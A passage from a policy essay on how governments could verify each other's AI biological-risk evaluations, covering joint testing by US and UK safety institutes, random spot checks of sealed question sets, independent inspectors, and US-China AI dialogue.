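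National institutes have so far published nothing resembling a common biological test. The closest precedents are the American and British tests of late 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) call their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a joint one, with biology among its four subjects, but each institute ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) mentions only the American results on biology, so the British institute may have kept its own private. NIST described the two institutes' later work on OpenAI's o1 as "separate but complementary tests". Even close allies could therefore work together on biology without adopting a single scope.

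A wider network of institutes has run joint exercises, but on other subjects. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run in November 2024, which Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls a proof of concept. The second exercise tested models in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which does not list China among the participants. In 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

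The institutes may have avoided biology for many reasons, including a shortage of specialists. But it would make sense for governments to start with subjects such as language, where a list of what they test reveals little about their defences.

### What a partner needs to check

Under all these remedies, a partner can't tell whether a state tests for the most serious dangers without knowing what it tests, which is the information the state is trying to protect. Stiefel and colleagues argue that any transparency scheme needs a clear threat model, since otherwise nobody knows which information to collect. A government that refused to discuss its threat model could make its tests look thorough even if they missed the most serious dangers.

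However, a partner can check much of what it might want to check without knowing the tests' scope. Dates and model versions help show that the state runs tests, and STREAM's measurement criteria help show that it runs them competently. If a company delays a release or adds safeguards after a bad result, somebody is evidently acting on the results. The partner needs the scope only to judge whether the tests cover the right threats.

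Spot checks could partly answer that last question. Suppose the state deposits a sealed copy of its 1,000 questions with a neutral body, and the partner picks 20 at random to inspect. If a tenth of the questions were worthless, the partner would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. In a balanced test, the 20 questions would include about two from each category and reveal no priority. In the lopsided test, five or six would probably concern C, and the partner might well notice the emphasis. A state can therefore allow spot checks of a balanced test much more safely than of one weighted toward the threats it fears most.

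A rival that inspected even 20 real questions could learn dangerous content. It would be safer for an independent inspector to read the whole test and report only whether it met an agreed standard. Stiefel and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for data about biological research. They would keep the data in a neutral repository, ideally under an international organisation, with vetted outside bodies as impartial arbiters. They warn that a breach could damage national security and destroy trust. A store of several countries' uplift tests would be an obvious target for spies.

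The inspector also needs to be independent of the state under review. Since 2013, 43 members of the Convention have taken part in six voluntary peer reviews, in which a country may open its laboratories or safety documents to foreign experts. Stiefel and colleagues report that critics have called these reviews largely illusory because the organising countries control the aims, the process and access to the results. An inspection of uplift tests would have the same weakness if the state under review picked the inspector and decided what to show.

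They also suggest establishing what ordinary biological research looks like and investigating departures from it, instead of agreeing on a detailed threat model. A partner could likewise compare a state's uplift test with a typical one and ask about any differences. But each state would then have a reason to keep its test typical. This would protect its priorities, but it would also make the state slower to test for an unusual threat that only its own scientists had noticed.

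The United States and China currently have no agreement on testing that either side could verify. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that their dialogue has no means of enforcement or verification, and treats it as a set of voluntary measures to reduce tension.

Both governments should still expect the other to study whatever it receives. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials recommended the talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". Chinese officials can read that too, so they will presumably be careful about what they disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that the durability of the planned channel for reporting AI incidents will depend on how the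 two sides protect sensitive information. An exchange about biological tests would be at least as delicate. If the two governments later want evidence that each other's tests are serious, they could start with a harmless proxy task that both run on the same open model, because neither would have to explain which threat it had in mind.
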